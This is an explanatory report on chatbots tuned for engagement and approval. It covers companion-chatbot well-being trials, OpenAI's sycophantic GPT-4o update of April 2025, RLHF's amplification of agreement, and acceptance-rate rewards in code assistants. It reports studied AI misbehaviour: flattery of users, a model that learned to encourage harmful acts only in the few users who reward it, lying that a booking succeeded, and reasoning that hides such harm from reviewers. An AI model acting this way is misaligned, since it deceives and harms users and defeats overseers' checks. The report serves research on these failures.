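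The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the trial tested only five doses and one model. The researchers also had an AI grader score replies from 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama with λ at 0.28. If the curve holds for other models, a company that tuned such a model for engagement would make it somewhat warmer and stop near the point where attachment is also strongest. Users' distaste for extreme warmth would protect them only from versions they were unlikely to get attached to anyway.

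Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this had no effect on their health or on how much they liked it. Even without memory, the warm chatbots seemed more personalised to them than the cold ones.

### Well-being after a month

The difference in emotional health between warm and cold settings was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so a sizeable average benefit or harm is unlikely. For social health, the data are consistent with a benefit of up to 0.10 standard deviations.

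The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who talked about their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had had only one session. The policy group was doing better than the single-session group, while the emotional group was doing about the same. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations took up time participants could have spent more usefully, but did not make anyone worse off. The comparison with the single-session group is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the different trials.

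It is also the only comparison with people who had little or no contact with the chatbot. The randomised part of the trial compares one kind of daily chatbot with another. It shows that making a chatbot more relationship-seeking increased attachment without improving health, but not whether having a chatbot is better than having none.

### Do chatbots make people lonely?

Several other studies link heavy chatbot use with loneliness. Most of that evidence is correlational, and the link could arise because lonely people use chatbots more.

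The largest dataset comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as pet names or requests for support. They also surveyed 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, some chosen at random and others for their exceptionally heavy use. Even among the heavy users, most showed hardly any of these signs. A small group accounted for much of the emotional use, and some people showed signs of it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore be a poor description of the people most likely to be attached.

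In the survey, heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so they may not be typical.

The same collaboration ran a randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

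Phang and colleagues had earlier reported some benefits of voice over text "when controlling for usage duration". This adjustment can undo the randomisation. If the engaging voice keeps lonely people talking for longer, participants with equal usage will be different kinds of people in the two groups. The trial also lost many of the 2,539 people who had signed up. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was the reason.

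The trial's data show that the link with heavy use is hard to interpret. People who had less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, a correlation of −0.09. People who used it more lost more social contact, a correlation of −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Yet people with little contact at the start gained contact on average, even though they also used ChatGPT slightly more. Phang and colleagues suspect regression to the mean. A very low score on a first questionnaire often reflects an unusually bad week, so the next score tends to be higher whatever the person does.

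### Companionship and the purpose of use

People use companion apps for many reasons, and the reason appears to matter. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

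Across all users, more intense use went with higher well-being. The researchers' intensity score resembles a bond score because it combined time spent and the number of chatbots used with answers to questions about emotional connection and daily habits. But users whose main purpose was companionship reported lower well-being than others, and for them the link with intensity disappeared. In the researchers' model, each unit of intensity went with a 0.30 increase in well-being among other users, and with almost exactly no change (0.30 − 0.31) among companionship users.

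If a company compared bond scores with well-being across all its users, it would find a reassuring positive correlation, but this would come from people who use the app mainly for fun or information. Among people who use it for companionship, the group the score is supposed to describe, a higher score would not indicate that a user is happier.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed each person once, so their data cannot establish the claim in Stanford University's (2026) summary of the study that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. They state that unhappiness may instead lead people to seek companionship from chatbots. People with few close friends were more likely to use the app for company, but this use did not appear to offset or worsen the effect of having few friends.

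In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensely people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. People who were still heavily engaged a year later spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links (0.17 × 0.14) gives a drop of only about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being for each standard deviation of engagement. Both links rely on answers from the same follow-up survey, so they don't show which change came first. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people and then turn to a chatbot.

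*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness appeared to lead people to chatbots for companionship, and that this use may in turn have made them lonelier. If so, a lonely user's growing engagement would be partly a symptom of loneliness and partly a cause of it, but the company would record it as success.

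Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and participants saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, although fewer people answered that survey. General well-being and mood did not change significantly.

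Attachment was probably not the cause, since 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. A chatbot can apparently displace some human contact by being the easiest place to ask a question. Unlike the study by Kirk and colleagues and the MIT trial, this one had a randomised group that went without AI. But the effect is small, and people who knew they were giving up AI may have made an extra effort to see friends. The study does not show what would happen if someone with few friends gave up a companion app.

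### The case for attachment

Many users say that chatbots help them, and some experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots improved mood in the short term, reduced loneliness and in some cases helped to prevent suicide. In their own survey, many Character.AI users described emotional support and relief from loneliness, alongside complaints of excessive use and withdrawal from other people. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, warm chatbots improved mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did immediately after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month.

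A conversation with a chatbot may ease a lonely evening without bringing any long-term gain. That relief still has value, and a monthly questionnaire could easily miss it.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied 183 people over 21 days and found that daily conversations with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. The comparison group played word games, which were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). However, with only about 90 people in each group, the trial would often have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect that Zhao and colleagues measured was a quarter of that size.

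Attachment is also not harmful in itself. People can feel sad when they finish a long novel without the novel having been bad for them. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good human relationships too, while attachment deepens and continues to bring benefits. They were concerned because attachment grew while the feeling of being understood declined and health stayed the same. Their results suggest that attachment was poor evidence of benefit, but give no reason to think that it harmed the average participant.

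These results may not carry over to real companion apps, partly because participants in the trials talked to a chatbot that somebody else had picked, often on topics from a list. A person who seeks out a companion and shapes its character may gain more from it. A 2026 paper on a 28-day ChatGPT trial is titled *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, though it also concludes that assigned support can change people's preferences. Chosen use could equally be riskier. Phang and colleagues expect assigned tasks to dampen emotional use, because most such use is voluntary. Five or ten minutes a day is also far less than the heaviest users spend.

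Four weeks may also be too short for either friendship or harm to develop, and rare but serious cases can be lost in an average. About 800 people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had a warm chatbot. If the chatbot had made four of them worse by one standard deviation, the group's average would have fallen by 0.005 standard deviations, a tenth of the margin of error.

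## ChatGPT and training on users' approval

General assistants such as ChatGPT collect approval rather than affection points. Users can give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use those clicks as a reward in training. A thumbs-up is a better measure of what users need than a message count, because the user has at least judged the answer. But people often judge an answer before they have acted on it, and they may like it only because it agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT whose answers flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

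### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The new version was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes such a model on examples of ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. The rewards reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

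For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment. It did not give the reward weights or the results of removing each change in turn, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the click-based reward. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

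A small change in the weights given to different rewards can reverse what training favours. Suppose a user is wrong about something, and take some invented numbers. The primary reward gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees, while the reward from clicks gives 0.5 to the correction and 1.0 to the agreement. If the click reward has 40% of the weight, the correction scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 and the agreement scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76. If it has 50%, the scores are 0.75 and 0.80, and training favours agreement.

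Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impression against the good results, and it went ahead with the launch. It later described this as the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

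*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives further details from a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on users, and one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

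OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both versions can be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was. OpenAI's posts also do not mention daily return. In the longer one, OpenAI says only that its A/B tests look at clicks, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns".

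Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* says that the company trained the model on return visits. The clicks helped shape HH, and return visits helped OpenAI choose it. Clicks, side-by-side preferences and return visits all depend on whether users like the model, so if flattery raises one of them, it will probably raise the others. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence for HH than it seemed.

The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it wanted to keep because it was better at maths, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update, HH, was available for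 only a few days, so it can hardly account for most of these cases, and a list of cases cannot show how often the chatbot was the cause.

### How approval can teach agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They considered prompts where the user believes something false, so an answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. They used the same idealised form of reinforcement learning as Wahi's five-answer example, which weights each answer by e^(β × reward), where a larger β means more optimisation pressure.

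Let p be the share of answers that agree with the user before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among the correcting ones. Then:

change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Everything on the right is positive except possibly m₁ − m₀, so sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

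In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold, and before training the model agrees 20% of the time. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

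| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreement | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 8 | 6.41 | 86% |

The raters' preference is mild and never changes, yet with enough training the model agrees with the mistake most of the time. Strong knowledge of the subject can protect the model, because p(1 − p) is small when it rarely agrees with the mistake. If it initially agrees in only 1 of 1,000 answers, training with β = 2 raises this to just over 2 in 1,000.

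Light training can also give false reassurance, because strong optimisation depends more on the best-scoring answers than on the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3 because it is unusually charming. Agreeing answers average only 0.3. Starting again from 20%, the share that agree falls to 17% at β = 0.5, then rises to 21% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 2. A developer who checked at β = 0.5 would have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

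Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding pressure from a user who was wrong. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-n selection, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. Optimising for approval can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others, and an overall average could hide both changes.

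Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person already holds the mistaken belief. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are an especially risky reward, because they come from the user who asked the question.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three collections of human ratings. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, an open platform where users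 choose between two chatbots' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries.

Raters often favoured answers that agreed with users who were right, which isn't sycophancy. The datasets differed most on claims that deserved a challenge. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters use the chatbots they rate, so this result fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. The support is weak, though, because the datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions.

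Rewards can favour agreement even when they don't come from humans. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, using an AI judge to apply the rules. Copies trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to show its opposite. The effect went in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

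Memory can increase sycophancy without further training. In tests on 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence in 2025 of a broad effect.

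### Which stage of training makes models sycophantic

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that most sycophancy is in place before a model learns anything from preferences. The researchers tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text (*pretraining*), then to imitate example answers to instructions (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*preference training*). The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses on three tests.

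| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
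| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. After fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

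The 92% figure understates what preference training can add, because it includes agreement that was there from the start. Even a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3's score on that test rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training, and more than a third of that rise, 7.2 points, came from preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the same test, came in a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check, so approval cannot directly explain it.

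Yang and colleagues also estimated how sycophantic the training examples were. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. But within the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so preference training rewarded sycophancy to some degree.

The main weakness of the argument is that other companies' leading models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference training. Human approval might have made those models sycophantic, and the new model could then have learned sycophancy by imitating their answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

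*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why earlier studies disagreed. Most of them counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends on both how far the user's suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose one model favours the correct option over a wrong one by 1 unit of log-odds and another favours it by 4. If the user's suggestion shifts both by 2 units towards the wrong option, only the first model changes its answer, though the suggestion influenced both equally. Later training makes models hold their answers much more firmly, so counting changed answers can make them look less sycophantic even when they give the user's claim as much weight as before.

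Yao and colleagues measured influence and firmness separately in 13 versions of open models, using multiple-choice questions. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. After pretraining alone, models already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and gave a professor's opinion more weight than that of a stranger who was usually wrong. The tendency to give in to an objection mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models largely kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

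This behaviour had already appeared after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, which suggests that the effect depends on what is in the preference data.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on Tülu 3, which both tested along with the pretrained Llama model it came from. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the model slightly less likely to give up a correct answer, while Yao and colleagues found that it made the model more likely to. The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference. Yao and colleagues' bare objection gave no reason or alternative answer, whereas Yang and colleagues' objections grew more forceful and later included justifications and citations. When Yao and colleagues' user did name an alternative, the pretrained Llama model also switched about half the time.

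The stage-by-stage results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which describes how a reward changes a model from wherever it starts. A model can learn most of its sycophancy from example answers and still become more sycophantic when its developer adds a reward that favours agreement. GPT-4o had already been through several rounds of training when OpenAI added the clicks, so the question is how they changed it further. The results do count against the broader claim that human approval is the main source of sycophancy in all models. But both studies rely mainly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and neither examined training on clicks from live users.

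### When only a few users reward harmful advice

An average approval score can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, revised 2025). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now long-outdated model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

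In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. In another, a chatbot's booking tool failed, but users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. At first, the model behaved well almost all the time in both settings. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful plans in the first setting. In the second, it either lied that the booking had succeeded or suggested that the user might not want to travel after all.

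The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else suitable advice.

Training would favour this strategy because it earns the highest average rating. Suppose 98 users in 100 rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and the other two do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, while giving everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and give each the response it prefers earns 1.00. The company would see a small improvement in its ratings, and anyone who read a random sample of conversations would find that about 98% were fine.

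Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed the change. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to three quarters of the data, although the model's scores on the standard tests improved. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. With the filter, the booking chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

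When the researchers let the trained model reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so reading its reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem.

The experiment shows that a model can learn this strategy through fairly simple training if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. Later evidence makes the concern more plausible. In Biddulph and Carroll's 2026 experiments, optimisation also led a model to agree with users' delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own analysis in 2025 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is far below the 2% in the simulation, but it amounted to about 560,000 people at ChatGPT's size then. The figure doesn't show whether such users would reward harmful answers. The best evidence on that comes from ratings of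 real conversations.

### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of *disempowerment*. They use this term for when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards, they mainly recorded the potential for such harm. Examples include a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, declares a partner "toxic", or writes every message in a romance for the user to send.

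Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Across all three kinds, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

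The pattern changed when the transcript suggested that harm had occurred. Ratings were well below average if users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them; "it wasn't me", one wrote. But ratings were still above average if users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, since people who believe that a chatbot has uncovered a plot against them have no reason to rate it poorly.

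A thumbs-down can record harm if the user notices it and returns to the conversation to report it. A thumbs-up given right after the answer comes too early to reflect a message that goes wrong the next day, and a user who never discovers that a belief is false may never change the rating.

The comparison is limited because users choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, which someone may have liked because it was useful in other ways. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that users generally notice and dislike such answers.

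Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had a Claude model write up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This broader reward thus avoided most of the bias in users' raw ratings, which fits OpenAI's explanation that its primary reward had limited sycophancy, but it did not steer the model away from disempowering answers.

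### What agreeable advice does to people

Claude's users chose what to talk about, so their ratings cannot show how agreement affects an ordinary person. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign people to agreeable or disagreeable advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues details two experiments with 1,604 people in total.

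In the preprint's first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' average answers were when the AI sided with them.

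| What participants reported | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People who received agreeable advice were less willing to repair the relationship, but they liked and trusted the AI more and were more inclined to return. A company that measured approval or whether users planned to return would have preferred the agreeable version in both experiments. Participants described the agreeable and disagreeable models as objective or fair about equally often, so many seem not to have noticed the bias. The agreeable version was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which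 may be one reason its users were less willing to repair the relationship.

The effects held across differences in age, personality and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to an unusually vulnerable group. But the experiment compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side. Some participants in the live conversations may have been in the right, and the disagreeable version would have criticised them anyway, so unfair criticism could explain part of the difference. The experiment does not show how either version compares with balanced advice. It also measured intentions after a single conversation, and the researchers did not check whether people apologised or came back to the AI.

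### Return visits as a measure of usefulness

OpenAI's case for counting return visits is that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", as spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Times*. The argument has some merit. A single click can reward a pleasant answer, but someone who keeps getting broken code or wrong directions will probably try another product. A return visit can also reflect the user's experience after the answer, which an immediate thumbs-up cannot.

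Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

Return visits are a poor check on flattery, though, if flattery brings people back. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the agreeable version, and employees said that HH's users returned more often. OpenAI also knew from its 981-person trial with MIT that the heaviest users tended to fare worst, but it did not know why.

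In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusions, and some users complained that it was colder. That October, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal by making ChatGPT's answers more accurate or by making it friendlier so that users became more attached to it.

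## Code assistants rewarded for accepted suggestions

Programmers can often judge an AI's output better than people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT, because they usually know what the code should do and can run it within minutes. Programming assistants collect their judgements automatically. While a programmer types, the assistant shows a suggestion in grey, which may be the end of a word or a whole function. The programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to reject it. The *acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions that the programmer accepts.

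Counting accepted suggestions leaves out what happens before and after the keypress. A programmer may spend ten seconds reading a suggestion, accept it, rewrite half of it and discover a fault in the rest a month later. This is logged as one acceptance, just as it would be if the programmer had accepted a closing bracket.

### How acceptance became a measure of productivity

The best-known evidence for the measure comes from GitHub, which makes the assistant Copilot. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "Copilot helps me finish tasks faster", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

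Programmers accepted 27% of Copilot's suggestions. The acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with their self-reported productivity score, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. No other measure correlated more strongly. To the researchers' surprise, measures of whether the code lasted had weaker correlations, and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had none. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft worth tinkering with may help more than a correct but obvious line.

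The survey measured how productive people felt, which can differ from how fast they work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* describes a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The slowdown may no longer apply, since the tools date from early 2025, but the misjudgement is a problem for any measure based on a survey.

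Ziegler and colleagues warned against optimising acceptance blindly, because an assistant could raise the rate by splitting each suggestion in two. Suppose a programmer accepts three suggestions out of ten. After the split, the programmer accepts both halves of those three and rejects the first half of the other seven. That makes six acceptances out of 13, so the rate rises from 30% to 46%. The programmer gets the same code but has to press Tab twice as often.

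### When a suggestion saves time

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when showing a suggestion is worthwhile. In a simplified version, let V be the time it takes to check the suggestion, E the time to edit it after accepting it, W the time to write the code by hand, and p the chance of acceptance. Then:

average time without the suggestion = W

average time with it = V + pE + (1 − p)W

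The suggestion saves time if p(W − E) is greater than V, which gives:

p > V / (W − E)

If checking takes 5 seconds, editing 10 and writing 30, the chance of acceptance has to exceed 5/20, or 25%. If the code is tricky and checking takes 15 seconds, that chance has to exceed 75%.

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), the same team had 21 programmers label recordings of their own Copilot sessions. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of their time, more than any other activity. The programmers accepted some suggestions before checking them properly, often to see the code with syntax highlighting. They later edited 53% of these, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked first. Acceptance counts therefore include some suggestions that the programmer only wanted to look at more closely.

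Mozannar and colleagues could not predict checking times well from Copilot's logs, so they proposed hiding any suggestion with a low predicted chance of acceptance. They estimated that Copilot could hide 52.9% of its suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 91.3% of those anyway. In their test data, programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter would hide 529 of the 1,000, including 46 that programmers would have accepted. That leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, so the rate rises to 38% while the number of acceptances falls by a fifth. (The researchers' own formula gives 45.6%, which they expected to be an overestimate.)

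The filter may still be worthwhile. With the invented times above, developers save 2,645 seconds from 529 fewer checks and lose 920 seconds from the 46 lost acceptances. But the acceptance rate alone cannot show this, since it would also have risen if the filter had hidden much more of the useful code.

Acceptance is a riskier guide when an assistant uses it to choose between suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible length, and scored the pieces with a model that predicted acceptance. When at least one line of the solution was in place, the highest-scoring piece covered no more than a fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and was a single token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) for at least 40. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, so the bias towards short pieces may partly reflect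 what Copilot tended to show.

### Cursor's reward for its Tab model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses acceptances directly as a training reward. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

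expected reward from a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

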